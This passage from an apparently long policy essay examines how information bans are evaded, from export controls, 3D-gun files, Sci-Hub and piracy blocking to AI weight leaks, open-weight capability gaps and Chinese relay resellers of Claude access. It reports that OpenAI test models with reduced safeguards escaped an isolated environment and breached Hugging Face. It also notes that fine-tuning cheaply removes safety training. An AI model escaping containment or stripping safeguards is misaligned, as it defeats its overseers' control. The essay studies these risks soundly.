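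Even so, 167 strong products were enough to defeat any attempt to deny encryption to a government or company that wanted it. But if the controls were meant to keep most foreign email and web traffic easy to intercept, weak default settings probably served that aim well for several years.

### Defense Distributed's gun files

Defense Distributed, a Texas group founded by Cody Wilson, put the files for a mostly plastic pistol online in early May 2013. Because anyone in the world could download them, the State Department demanded within days that the group take them down while officials decided whether they were technical data on the Munitions List. The group complied, but people had already downloaded the files more than 100,000 times, and file-sharing sites abroad carried copies. The department decided about two years later that posting the files required its approval.

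The group sued in 2015. A federal appeals court voted two to one against suspending the restriction during the lawsuit and did not decide the free speech question. The majority reasoned that files posted in the meantime would stay online for good, even if the government eventually won. The judge who first restrained the Observer and the Guardian in 1986 had relied on much the same argument. That argument works well when the material is still secret, as the *Spycatcher* manuscript largely was, but the pistol files had already been public for three years.

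In 2018 the State Department agreed in a settlement to let the group publish and to pay nearly $40,000 towards its costs. The group put the files back on its website on 27 July. Four days later a federal judge in Seattle blocked the settlement at the request of several states, though his order did not stop the group from sending files to customers inside the United States.

Rules issued in 2020 moved responsibility for most such files to the Commerce Department, though a further court order delayed the change until 2021. Commerce does not normally restrict published material, but it made an exception for files that are ready for a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool and produce a complete firearm or its frame or receiver. These files remain under export control even if someone has posted them online without restriction.

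The takedown demand kept Defense Distributed from openly posting its later designs for about five years, because the group had a known founder, a Texas address and a lot to lose. The demand did not delay anyone who wanted the original pistol files. The Commerce rule can likewise deter an identifiable American publisher, but it has much less effect on an anonymous designer in another country.

### Sci-Hub

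The academic publisher Elsevier had no such hold over Alexandra Elbakyan, a programmer from Kazakhstan who started Sci-Hub in 2011. The site gives away paywalled research papers. It obtained many of them using the login details of people at subscribing universities, and it kept a copy of each paper for later readers. Closing those accounts could therefore cut off its supply of new papers but not remove the copies it already had.

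Elsevier won an injunction against Sci-Hub in New York in 2015 and $15 million in damages in 2017. The American Chemical Society won another $4.8 million in Virginia later that year, along with an order that also covered firms helping the site, such as domain registrars. Sci-Hub's founder, Alexandra Elbakyan, did not defend either case and had no assets in the United States for the publishers to seize. Sci-Hub lost several web addresses and moved to new ones, which readers had to find. By March 2017 its database held about two-thirds of all scholarly articles.

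A lawsuit in India had more effect on Sci-Hub than the American judgments, which involved larger sums, because its operator, Elbakyan, cared about the result. Publishers sued in Delhi in December 2020. Elbakyan had many supporters among Indian scientists and thought she could win there, so she chose to fight the case. She promised the court that she would add no new papers while it was pending. Apart from a large batch in 2021, Sci-Hub mostly stopped growing, so readers who wanted recent papers had to go elsewhere. In August 2025, the Delhi court ordered Indian internet providers to block the site.

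### Blocking many sites instead of one

A country that cannot shut down a foreign site can order its own internet providers to block it. Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, studied three rounds of court-ordered blocking in Britain: The Pirate Bay in May 2012, 19 video piracy sites in November 2013 and 53 more in November 2014. The blocks made the pirated films and programmes harder to reach but did not remove them from the internet.

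The researchers used data from a company that records what volunteers do online. Everybody in Britain faced the same blocks at the same time, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. The researchers instead compared people by how often they had visited the blocked sites beforehand, since the blocks would affect someone who had visited 50 times a month far more than someone who had never visited. If heavy and light users had followed parallel trends before the blocks, and heavy users then changed their behaviour more, the blocks were the likely cause.

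Visits to The Pirate Bay fell by about 80% to 95% among the groups that had used it more than occasionally. Its users moved to other piracy sites or to services that hid their location, and the block produced no lasting rise in the use of paid streaming. After the larger rounds of blocks in 2013 and 2014, however, affected users increased their visits to paid streaming sites by 7% to 12%, and some people who had not visited such sites before apparently subscribed. In 2014, affected users also visited the remaining piracy sites less. The researchers' explanation is that people who lose one site usually know another, but if they lose all the sites they know, they have to search for a replacement, learn to use it and risk malicious software.

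However, most of the heaviest pirates kept using piracy sites. The 2014 data include 122 people who had visited the blocked sites at least 50 times a month. Their average visits to all piracy sites, blocked and unblocked, fell from about 264 a month to 78, while their visits to paid sites rose from one to about three. These are raw averages for a small group, but they suggest that paid viewing did not replace much of the lost piracy.

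The evidence for 2014 is the strongest because it covers 24,620 individuals. For the earlier rounds, the company released only averages for ten groups of users. Under a stricter statistical test, the rise in paid streaming after the 2013 blocks was no longer significant at the 5% level. Each round also had only about three months of data after the blocks. TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Decreases Internet Traffic, Research Finds* describes a later study in which widespread blocking reduced traffic but did not clearly increase paid viewing. TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds* describes another later study that found more legal use, though nobody had yet tested how long the increase lasted.

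Removing files seems to work better than removing links to them. Danaher and colleagues point to the closure of Megaupload, which stored more than 25 petabytes of mostly pirated material. After it closed, digital revenue from Hollywood films rose by 6.5% to 8.5%. When the authorities closed Kino.to, a German site that only linked to films stored elsewhere, new linking sites replaced it. But closing a site that stores files usually requires help from the country where its servers are, and a permissive jurisdiction may refuse.

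### Bans that left no story

These cases are a biased sample, because a ban that fails in public produces headlines, lawsuits and books, while one that works may leave nothing for a historian to find. Suppose governments impose 100 bans and 20 of them fail. If historians hear about every failure but only one in 20 of the successes, they will know of 24 bans and conclude that 83% of bans fail, when the true figure is 20%.

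Bans that attract little attention are rarely counted, but figures exist for secrecy orders under American patent law. If the head of a government agency decides that publishing an invention would harm national security, the patent office must issue a secrecy order and withhold both the application and the patent (Federal Register, 2025). *Invention Secrecy Activity* (Aftergood) reports 6,471 orders in effect at the end of the 2024 fiscal year, up from 5,915 four years earlier. Agencies obtained 356 new orders in 2024, and the patent office rescinded 40.

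This doesn't mean that 6,471 secrets are safe. The count includes old orders that agencies renew each year, and some may cover inventions that nobody wants to copy or that foreign engineers have since worked out independently. The patent office had no record of anyone patenting an invention released from secrecy in 2018, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2018). The inventions may have lost their commercial value by then, or the office may not have kept track. None of the orders issued in 2024 was a "John Doe" order, the type that binds private inventors, so most of the people affected, unlike Wright and Wilson, probably worked for the government or its contractors and had little reason to defy the orders.

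The best evidence that such orders can work comes from the Second World War, when the patent office made more than 11,000 applications secret, about one in 25. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, took new technical terms from the titles of these patents and searched for them in other patents and in the wider literature. The terms rarely appeared until after the war, which suggests that the inventions had stayed out of public view. Secrecy also led companies to move their patenting away from the affected fields until at least 1960, and inventors built less on patents that had been secret for a long time.

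The original 1940 law did not stop inventors from disclosing an invention by applying for a patent abroad first. Congress closed this gap in 1941 by forbidding Americans to file abroad without permission. Most of the permissions officials gave were for Britain, which had its own secrecy system. The ban held under favourable conditions: the patent office knew who had each invention, the country was at war, and the main foreign destination had a matching restriction.

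There is also a bias in the other direction, since some failures leave no public trace either. Gross measured what appeared in print, so he would have missed secrets that spies took but did not publish. He left out the Manhattan Project's atomic bomb patents, which stayed secret long after most of the others, although Soviet agents had passed many of the project's secrets to Moscow during the war.

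### How far the comparison with weights goes

When a developer abroad openly releases a model, restricting an equivalent American model can punish its publisher or discourage the next one, but it can't restore secrecy, as with *Spycatcher* after July 1987. The weights of a closed model are closer to a wartime patent. Wright, Zimmermann and Wilson all wanted the public to have their work, but the developer of a closed model has a strong commercial reason to keep the weights private, even without a government order. A thief or a disloyal employee may want to publish them, while a foreign intelligence service that obtained them would probably not reveal that it had them.

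Printing a large model's weights as a book would be impractical. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would fill more than 900 million pages, even at one character per parameter and 3,000 characters a page. The legal argument for publication is also less certain for weights than for source code. Bernstein could argue that programmers read source code to exchange ideas, but nobody reads a list of weights that way. If regulators wanted to control the online release of weights, they could cite the rule on gun files as a precedent for limiting the usual exemption for published material, though a developer could still challenge the new limit in court.

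Anyone with a copy of *Spycatcher* could read it, and PGP ran on a home computer, but a large model needs a data centre. Most people who could download the weights would depend on someone else to run them. A foreign hosting company can therefore do what the newspapers did in Britain, by giving everybody access to something that only experts could otherwise use. A restricting country could block the host's website or put pressure on its chip suppliers. The British results suggest that blocking one popular host would do little if users already knew of others. They may also overstate how well blocking would work for AI models. British pirates could switch to Netflix, but a user barred from the best closed models has no authorised version to buy and may choose the best open-weight model instead.

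The value of delay also depends on what a restriction is meant to protect. The European Court of Human Rights called news "a perishable commodity", and a model's commercial lead is also perishable, because competitors keep releasing better models. Holding a model back for a year could therefore protect most of its developer's advantage. A year's delay does less to reduce the danger that someone will use the model to design a weapon, because a model that can help with this can still do so after newer ones overtake it. Here, delay is useful mainly if governments spend the time preparing defences.

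## Copying model weights and releasing equivalents abroad

A user barred from a closed model can still obtain weights if someone copies the restricted file, or if another developer publishes a model with similar capabilities. By 2026, far more people were almost certainly getting weights from published models, most of them Chinese, than from leaks, although leaks get more attention.

### From a first copy to a working model

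The person who first copies a set of weights is rarely the one who ends up using it. Someone else usually re-hosts the file on a public site or file-sharing network, so later users need no contact with the source. Others compress it by storing each parameter with fewer bits, which reduces accuracy somewhat but lets the model run on fewer chips. Some alter it by fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on new examples that can add a skill or remove the safeguards. Finally, someone runs the model for their own use or as a service for customers who never handle the file.

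The middle stages of the chain take little money or time. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite researchers who undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Meta model for under $200 of computing. Gomes (2026) reports in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a few dozen training examples and a few minutes were enough. Toh and Jain point out that safety tests before release therefore apply only to the original model. Users may be running a fifth-generation descendant that someone has compressed, merged with another model and uploaded again, and the developer cannot patch it or even learn that it exists. A restricting government has a better chance of intervening at the two ends of the chain, by preventing the first copy or by limiting the hardware that runs the last one.

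The first copy can come from the developer's own open release, a licensed recipient who passes the file on, a thief, or a company abroad that hosts the model lawfully. Licensed recipients caused the two best-known leaks.

### Leaks and thefts

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. On 3 March someone posted a file-sharing link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown notices to some sites that helped people download the files, but by mid-March hobbyists were running the smaller versions on laptops. In July Meta published the next generation, Llama 2, under a licence that let most companies use it commercially. The restriction therefore delayed people willing to use an unauthorised copy by a week, and businesses that wanted a licence by nearly five months.

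In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model built by the French developer Mistral to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. People who tried it noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's commercial model. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. The file was a compressed, watermarked copy of an older model that Mistral had built on Llama 2. Other users soon converted it back into a format suited to fine-tuning, although this couldn't restore the precision lost in compression. Mensch suggested that the uploader credit Mistral, but didn't demand that they take the file down. A watermark may help a developer identify which customer leaked a file, but it doesn't remove the copies already in circulation.

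Theft has also put weights into circulation. In October 2022 an intruder broke into NovelAI, an American company that sold AI-generated stories and pictures, and the weights of its image model soon appeared on file-sharing networks.

There seems to be no publicly confirmed theft of a leading closed model's weights in 2025 or 2026, but criminals have broken into companies that host models for others. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two intrusions at Fireworks, a Californian firm with more than 10,000 customers. In the first, a criminal group took billing details and credentials. In the second, intruders reached the firm's development machines through an outside cloud provider and took datasets and what Fireworks called other AI-related data. Fireworks did not report that they had taken weights. Still, the second intrusion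 shows why a host's own security may not be enough, because the weak point was a supplier.

A break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 exposed internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models, according to The Indian Express' *Hugging Face confirms data breach by AI agent*. The intruders were OpenAI models. OpenAI had been testing them with reduced safeguards in what it believed was an isolated environment, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount.

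The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened, because a company or intelligence service that stole weights for its own use would keep quiet. There also seems to be no public case of a foreign host handing over a closed model, though each foreign host that holds one adds to the risk of a leak.

### RAND's security levels

The standard work on preventing such thefts is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND Corporation report by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues. They listed 38 ways to attack a developer's weights, from bribing staff to compromising the hardware supply chain. They also defined five security levels, each based on the kind of attacker it would probably stop.

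| Level | Attackers it should stop | Approximate scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
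| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Among other measures, the RAND researchers advised developers to keep all copies of the weights on a small number of closely guarded systems, cut the number of staff with access, and narrow the software channels for reaching them. They considered level 5 unattainable at the time and thought developers would need help from national security agencies to reach it. The levels are expert judgements, and nobody has measured how often a developer at level 3 stops a syndicate. The levels are useful here mainly because they separate two kinds of intermediary. A developer needs level 3 against a criminal who steals a model to sell it, and level 4 or 5 against a foreign government that wants the weights for its own companies.

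Developers have published little that would let outsiders place them on this scale. Anthropic adopted a stricter security standard in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The standard aimed to stop most attackers, including criminal groups, but did not cover state-backed attackers or sophisticated insiders, which would put it at about level 3 at best. In OpenAI's accident of July 2026, test models got out of a sealed environment unnoticed. This was a containment failure and not a theft, but it suggests that the company probably can't rely on keeping a determined state out of such an environment.

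A law that applies only when a developer puts a model on sale would not prevent someone from stealing the model earlier. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing advanced models the way US regulators license aircraft, therefore called for the regulator to check security before training started and to keep checking until after release.

### The size of the file and the hardware it needs

A model's size affects copying and use differently. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, its weights total 11.2 trillion bits, or 1.4 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Transferring them at one gigabit per second takes a little over three hours.

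A developer can make remote theft much slower by limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, though this does not stop an employee from carrying them out on a drive. Anthropic's 2025 standard included such a limit. At ten megabits per second the same transfer would take 13 days, and at one megabit per second about 130, which gives the security team far longer to notice.

Running the model is harder. Nvidia's H200, a chip that many data centres use, has 141 gigabytes of memory. The weights take up almost all the memory of ten H200s, leaving 10 gigabytes in total for everything else, including the text the model is working on. At 16 bits per parameter, the file would be 5.6 terabytes and need 40 chips, so compression matters a great deal to anyone with a limited supply of chips.

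The actual file is somewhat larger than this calculation suggests, at about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Copying it would take about three and a half hours, and holding it would require twelve H200s. Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser, lists 64 or more chips in its configuration for serving the model to customers. Tom's Hardware quotes Mozilla as describing such a model as open but "not runnable by most who hold it". The makers of one widely used serving program put the minimum at eight of Nvidia's newer and larger GB300 chips.

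People with less hardware have to accept a weaker model. On the general ability index that Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the best open model of any size, and the best one for a single chip scored 23 points below it. This handicap shrinks with time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page collecting the research group's findings, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer hardware trailed the frontier by a year or less. Chip limits therefore delay small users, but probably won't keep them from reaching a given level of ability for many years.

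### Download gates and licences that exclude countries

Some developers publish weights behind a gate, usually a form that asks for the applicant's name, employer and country and requires them to accept a licence. The gate relies largely on what applicants enter, and it stops working once one of them uploads the weights elsewhere, as people have repeatedly done with Meta's models.

Meta and Tencent have gone further and excluded entire countries. When Meta released Llama 3.2 in September 2024, it denied individuals living in the European Union and companies based there the rights to the versions that could process images. It used a similar term for Llama 4 in 2025. But the exclusion didn't cover end users of products that contained the models, so an American company could in effect act as an intermediary by building one into an app and selling the app to Europeans. Tencent's Hunyuan licences,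 which exclude the EU, Britain and South Korea, are stricter on paper because they also forbid using the models' output in those places.

Both licences probably serve more to protect the developer from European and other regulators than to keep anyone from getting the model. If a student in Lyon downloads the file anyway, the developer can still show a regulator that it didn't offer the model in France, so it has little reason to pursue the student.

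Large companies have reasons to comply, because they employ lawyers who read licences, they can lose a lawsuit, and their customers may ask which models they use. It is less clear how far smaller users comply, and the best evidence is indirect. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced licences from models to the software projects that used them, and found that roughly a third of these steps replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones. It compared licence labels and did not count users in excluded countries, but developers who drop a model's conditions so often are unlikely to be strict about a geographical one.

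The legal basis is uncertain too. A licence clearly binds as a contract only someone who has accepted it, and a person who downloads a re-uploaded copy may never have done so. Copyright would bind even that person, but lawyers disagree about whether it covers model weights, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese summary of an analysis by the research firm RedMonk. Weights are numbers produced by an algorithm, so they may not count as a work with a human author.

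Chinese developers have begun attaching commercial conditions to their largest models. Moonshot's terms for Kimi K3 are tighter than those for Kimi K2. Alibaba released a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8-Max under a permissive licence but limited commercial use of the 2.4-trillion-parameter version, @IT reports. Such conditions can matter because few users can run models this large themselves, and the companies that host them are easy to find and sue, at least in countries whose courts will hear the case.

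### How far open models trail closed ones

A barred user has less reason to steal a closed model if an open one is nearly as good. Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones range from about two to ten months, mostly because they measure different things.

Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who researches language models, measures how many days each open-weight model's weights came out after the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high. He uses scores from a fixed version of the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many tests. By this method, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it came out, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. Kimi K3 had been 95 days behind, the earlier Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 130 days, and Amazon's Ergo 175 days.

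The gap also grows by one day each day until the next open release. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was still Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 against 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. By then, 93 days had passed since a closed model first scored 337. If open developers release a model that is 64 days behind and then release nothing for 120 days, the gap grows from 64 days to 184 and averages 124, nearly twice the gap at release.

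Other estimates of general ability are similar. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that open models had trailed by an average of four months since January, or eight points on its index. Eight points is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla estimated a lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Mozilla promotes open models, and its technology chief called the report partly advocacy, but its figure is close to Epoch's.

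These averages may make the open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, put the gap at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train for a public test deliberately, or its questions can end up in the training data by accident. The analysis predates the latest models, but the same caution applies to any index that uses public tests.

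For an export control, a model's dangerous abilities matter more than its average ones, and the best measurements of these concern hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) reported Kimi K3's results on two tests. CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The first test gave models 41 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs programs on web pages, and measured how far each model got towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model. It never achieved the most serious result, running the attacker's own code on the target machine, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

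The second test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models completed it in six and seven of ten.

For this comparison, the evaluators switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less help from those models than the scores imply. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The simulated network had no defenders and contained a deliberate path for the attacker, so one success in ten doesn't mean that the model could break into a well-run bank. UK AISI and CAISI based Kimi K3's overall cyber score on the browser test alone, so that score is less certain than the others.

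A separate AISI study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, expressed such results as a lag in months. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, whereas the gap for open models released between January and September 2025 had been six to ten months. Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* found in October 2026 that the newer GLM-5.3 matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier.

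Open models seem to trail by only about three or four months in general ability and six or seven in hacking, perhaps partly because of distillation from American models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was six to twelve months behind on the most dangerous cyber abilities, an estimate that held up reasonably well. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasted his estimate with the release of Kimi K3 ten weeks later, but did not separate general ability from hacking. A model can rival the best on everyday work and still fail to produce a complete attack in 41 tries.

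Open models can do harm even if they lag by six months. Epoch researchers reported in late October that GLM-5.3 could take security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users, and turn them into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Open models can also be far cheaper to run. According to AISI, one attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 at list prices with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro.

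### The case against restricting weights, and the reply

Gomes argues that restrictions on open weights can make AI less safe if governments offer users nothing in exchange. Most countries can't train an advanced model. Only 39 countries have public cloud data centres, and 30 of those offer specialised AI chips. If a country that can't train its own model loses legal access to good weights, Gomes expects its users to turn to unofficial copies, foreign cloud services and suppliers outside Western regulation, where nobody with an interest in safety can see what they do.

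The US government cut off Fable 5 in June 2026. Mint's *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reports that customers of OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, used the top American and Chinese developers' models about equally in May. In June, their use of the American models rose by two-thirds, while their use of the Chinese ones tripled. Mint attributes part of the shift to Washington's unpredictable decisions about access. The cutoff can't explain all of it, since GLM-5.2 came out the same month and Chinese models cost much less. Governments have also chosen Chinese models. Singapore's national language-model project moved to a base model from Alibaba's Qwen family, and the United Arab Emirates built its K2 Think model on Qwen, according to the National Law Review.

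Gomes's own evidence is less direct. He cites a survey by the consultancy Gartner in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that their employees were using banned AI tools. This shows that people ignore bans on useful software, but an employee who uses a banned chatbot is still using a hosted service whose operator can monitor for abuse. Gomes accepts some controls. He thinks subsidised, monitored cloud access would keep many users where their activity can be observed, and he would prefer to build safeguards into the chips.

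Restrictions on closed models can also hurt the people they are supposed to protect. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, it tried to use a leading commercial model to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder, but the model's safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The Indian Express reports that the company instead used GLM-5.2 on its own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving its systems.

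In June 2026, during the dispute over who should have access to Anthropic's Mythos, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open models had come so close to closed ones that strong hacking tools could no longer be kept in well-meaning hands. Measurements published over the following months don't support this for the strongest models. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had shown some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had recorded, and Kimi K3 was far below the best closed models in the July assessment.

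Those who favour restriction rely mainly on this remaining gap. According to AISI, it gives defenders who can use the best closed models a few months to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get the same ability without safeguards. A developer that publishes the weights also permanently gives up control over users. The safeguards that Chinese developers train into open models seem to add little protection. In tests by the non-profit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dangerous biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

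Defenders may already be using the time to prepare. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Nathan Lambert (2026), a researcher who has long supported open models, reconsidered their risks after a rush of critical software vulnerabilities in October 2026. He took reports of overstretched emergency teams as a sign that the system was working, because more people were finding and repairing flaws. But small companies and poorer countries patch more slowly, and many of them had no access to Mythos.

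These arguments apply to different models. A government that stops its own developers from publishing a model no better than Kimi K3 withholds little from anyone and probably sends some users to Moonshot. Keeping the strongest models closed still delays hackers by roughly half a year. The same may not be true of biological weapons, for which public measurements are much sparser and defences take longer to prepare.

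### Washington and Beijing

As of early December 2026, neither government appears to have restricted open releases by law. Toh and Jain note that in 2024 the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency concluded that the evidence did not yet justify limits on open weights and recommended that the government develop its ability to monitor them. American export rules still do not cover published weights, and Amazon has since released Ergo.

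The Trump administration has concentrated on Chinese models. In late July, less than a week after Moonshot presented Kimi K3, the White House suggested that it might ban American companies from using Chinese models or impose sanctions. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, circulated a letter against restrictions on open models, signed by Microsoft, IBM and Hugging Face, among others. Google and OpenAI joined a day later, and by the end of the week 235 companies had signed, @IT reports. Moonshot later published Kimi K3's weights under a custom licence, TechInformed confirms.

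A ban on American use would deprive Moonshot and Alibaba of customers, and perhaps of some of the income that pays for their next models. It would do little to stop someone in a third country from downloading the model weights. According to Mint, some officials also favoured trade blacklisting, which mainly restricts what a company can buy from American suppliers. That too would work slowly, by raising the developer's costs.

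Beijing supports its open-weight developers, including through a state fund of about $8 billion. So far, the companies themselves have limited the release of weights. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 in August while it completed safety work, according to Abdullahi in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. It must have released them by mid-October, when Epoch ranked GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model for hacking. RedMonk found that developers are generally taking longer to release weights after announcing a model, and that their reasons for waiting have shifted from safety reviews to commercial concerns. Meta, which did more than any other American company to establish open weights, has kept its newer Muse Spark model closed.

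The supply of free equivalents therefore depends on a few companies that have not yet shown how they will pay for them. If Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai followed Meta, the gap between open and closed models would start to widen with the next generation of closed models, and a stolen copy of one of those models would be worth more. The models the three companies had already published would stay in circulation.

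## Resellers, foreign subsidiaries and the checks meant to stop them

Models with published weights trail the best closed models by several months, so a programmer in Shanghai who wants the strongest model still needs hosted access, which OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell in mainland China. Some intermediaries supply it by running relays, servers that forward many customers' requests to a hosted model under accounts the customers do not own. Others are subsidiaries or shell companies that sign an ordinary contract in a country where the model is sold, then share the access with people elsewhere. Relays mostly serve individuals and small firms, while large Chinese companies tend to use subsidiaries.

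### The relay trade

*How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes a trade in which almost everyone does only one or two jobs and most participants never deal with each other directly. Account suppliers open accounts in bulk or buy them, and rely on other specialists for foreign phone numbers, payment cards and people willing to pass identity checks. Relay operators obtain these accounts, spread customers' requests across them and replace the ones that Anthropic closes. Their customers include students, professors, programmers and companies, as well as smaller resellers who buy access wholesale.

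Removing one operator therefore changes little. If Anthropic finds a relay and closes its accounts, the operator may go out of business, but its suppliers can sell accounts to competitors and its customers can easily move to another relay. Closing a supplier's accounts probably does more damage, because one supplier may serve many relays. A broker told the journalist Francis Cheng that relay operators ask him to arrange identity checks in batches, while individual customers ask for one or two.

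The Chinese government has mostly left the operators alone. An AI service that has not registered and passed a security assessment is illegal in China, but according to Qian, small operators usually escape punishment, and the risk rises as a business grows. That may help explain why so many of the firms in the trade are small. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* reports that six of the roughly 30 tenants in one ordinary Beijing office building were selling access to American models. DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* puts the number of resellers nationwide in the tens of thousands, though the figure is third-hand. TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* reports that Chinese authorities were warning about relays in June 2026.

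### More than 80,000 servers

The best measurement comes from Team Cymru, a company that studies internet traffic for security purposes. Its researchers scanned the internet for relays and confirmed 10,867 in eight days of data, according to *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026). The count later passed 80,000, but the trade may not have grown as much, because researchers who keep searching will find more relays even in a market that isn't growing.

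The first 10,867 relays were spread across 457 hosting networks. No hosting provider had more than about 11% of them, so about 9,700 would have stayed online if the largest provider had removed its relays. The software was far more concentrated, with about 87% of the relays running the same freely available program and another 12% running its predecessor. A change by Anthropic that broke the main program could therefore disrupt most of these relays at once, at least until someone updated the program.

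The concentration may partly reflect the method, since a scan of this kind probably recognises relays by how known programs respond and would miss relays that run something else. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced 17 commercial services and found that 11 ran on a different family of programs. The true number of relays could therefore be well above 80,000. The number of resellers is probably much lower, since one business can run many servers and a few friends who share a subscription can run a relay for themselves.

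Team Cymru also measured the traffic of 304 relays hosted by a few companies in the United States. Over eight days in late August, more than 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong sent these relays about 14 terabytes of data and received more than 7 terabytes back. Each address sent roughly 3.5 gigabytes on average, which is a large amount for text. An AI company that checked only where requests came from would have concluded that these users were in the United States.

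Seventeen relays sent requests directly to Anthropic, uploading about 81 gigabytes and downloading about 1.4, a ratio of 58 to 1. So much uploading could be a sign of large-scale automated querying, perhaps to gather training data for a rival model. It could also come from ordinary programming, because coding tools resend much of the conversation and the relevant files with each request and often get a short answer back. The researchers couldn't tell these uses apart because they couldn't see the prompts or the answers.

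### Why relays are cheaper than the official service

AI companies charge software users by the token, a unit of text usually a little shorter than a word. Relays typically charge 1 yuan for tokens that officially cost $1, according to Qian. At about 6.7 yuan to the dollar, that is 15 cents, an 85% discount. Qian gives 70–90% as the usual range of discounts.

Most of the discount in these prices has little to do with the restriction. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off*, which summarises Qian's findings, lists free trial credits, misused corporate discounts, stolen payment cards and subscriptions divided among dozens of people. If 40 people share a $200-a-month plan, each pays $5. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) adds chargebacks, in which a customer uses the service and then has the bank reverse the payment. Some operators may also sell their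 customers' prompts and answers as training data, though Qian found no proof that they do so systematically.

Most of these methods would be just as profitable if Anthropic sold its models in China. The grey-market price therefore mainly reflects how much fraud and account-sharing the company fails to stop. That price leaves out the risks to the customer, whose prompts may contain private source code that the relay operator can read and keep. *중 앤트, 클로드 몰래 쓰다 딱 걸렸다...앤스로픽 "우회접속 철벽차단"*, by the Korean journalist 최, reports that large Chinese AI companies generally avoid relays for this reason.

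The price of a separate account is a better guide to what the restriction costs users. Cheng reports that in November 2026 one online shop charged $180 a month to rent a subscription to Max, Anthropic's plan for heavy users, plus a one-off $20 for an identity check. An independent researcher paid about $190 for a Max account but never managed to log in. These prices are close to the $200 Anthropic charges for the larger Max plan, so buyers of a separate account get little or no discount.

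They may also lose the account. The founder of a small Chinese software company told Cheng that he had lost nearly 20 accounts to bans. If each ban cost him half a month of a $200 plan, he would have lost about $2,000, besides the interruptions to his work. He kept buying replacements for a while because Claude solved problems that other models couldn't, which suggests that some users find a restriction worth evading even when doing so is fairly expensive.

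### Whether customers get the model they pay for

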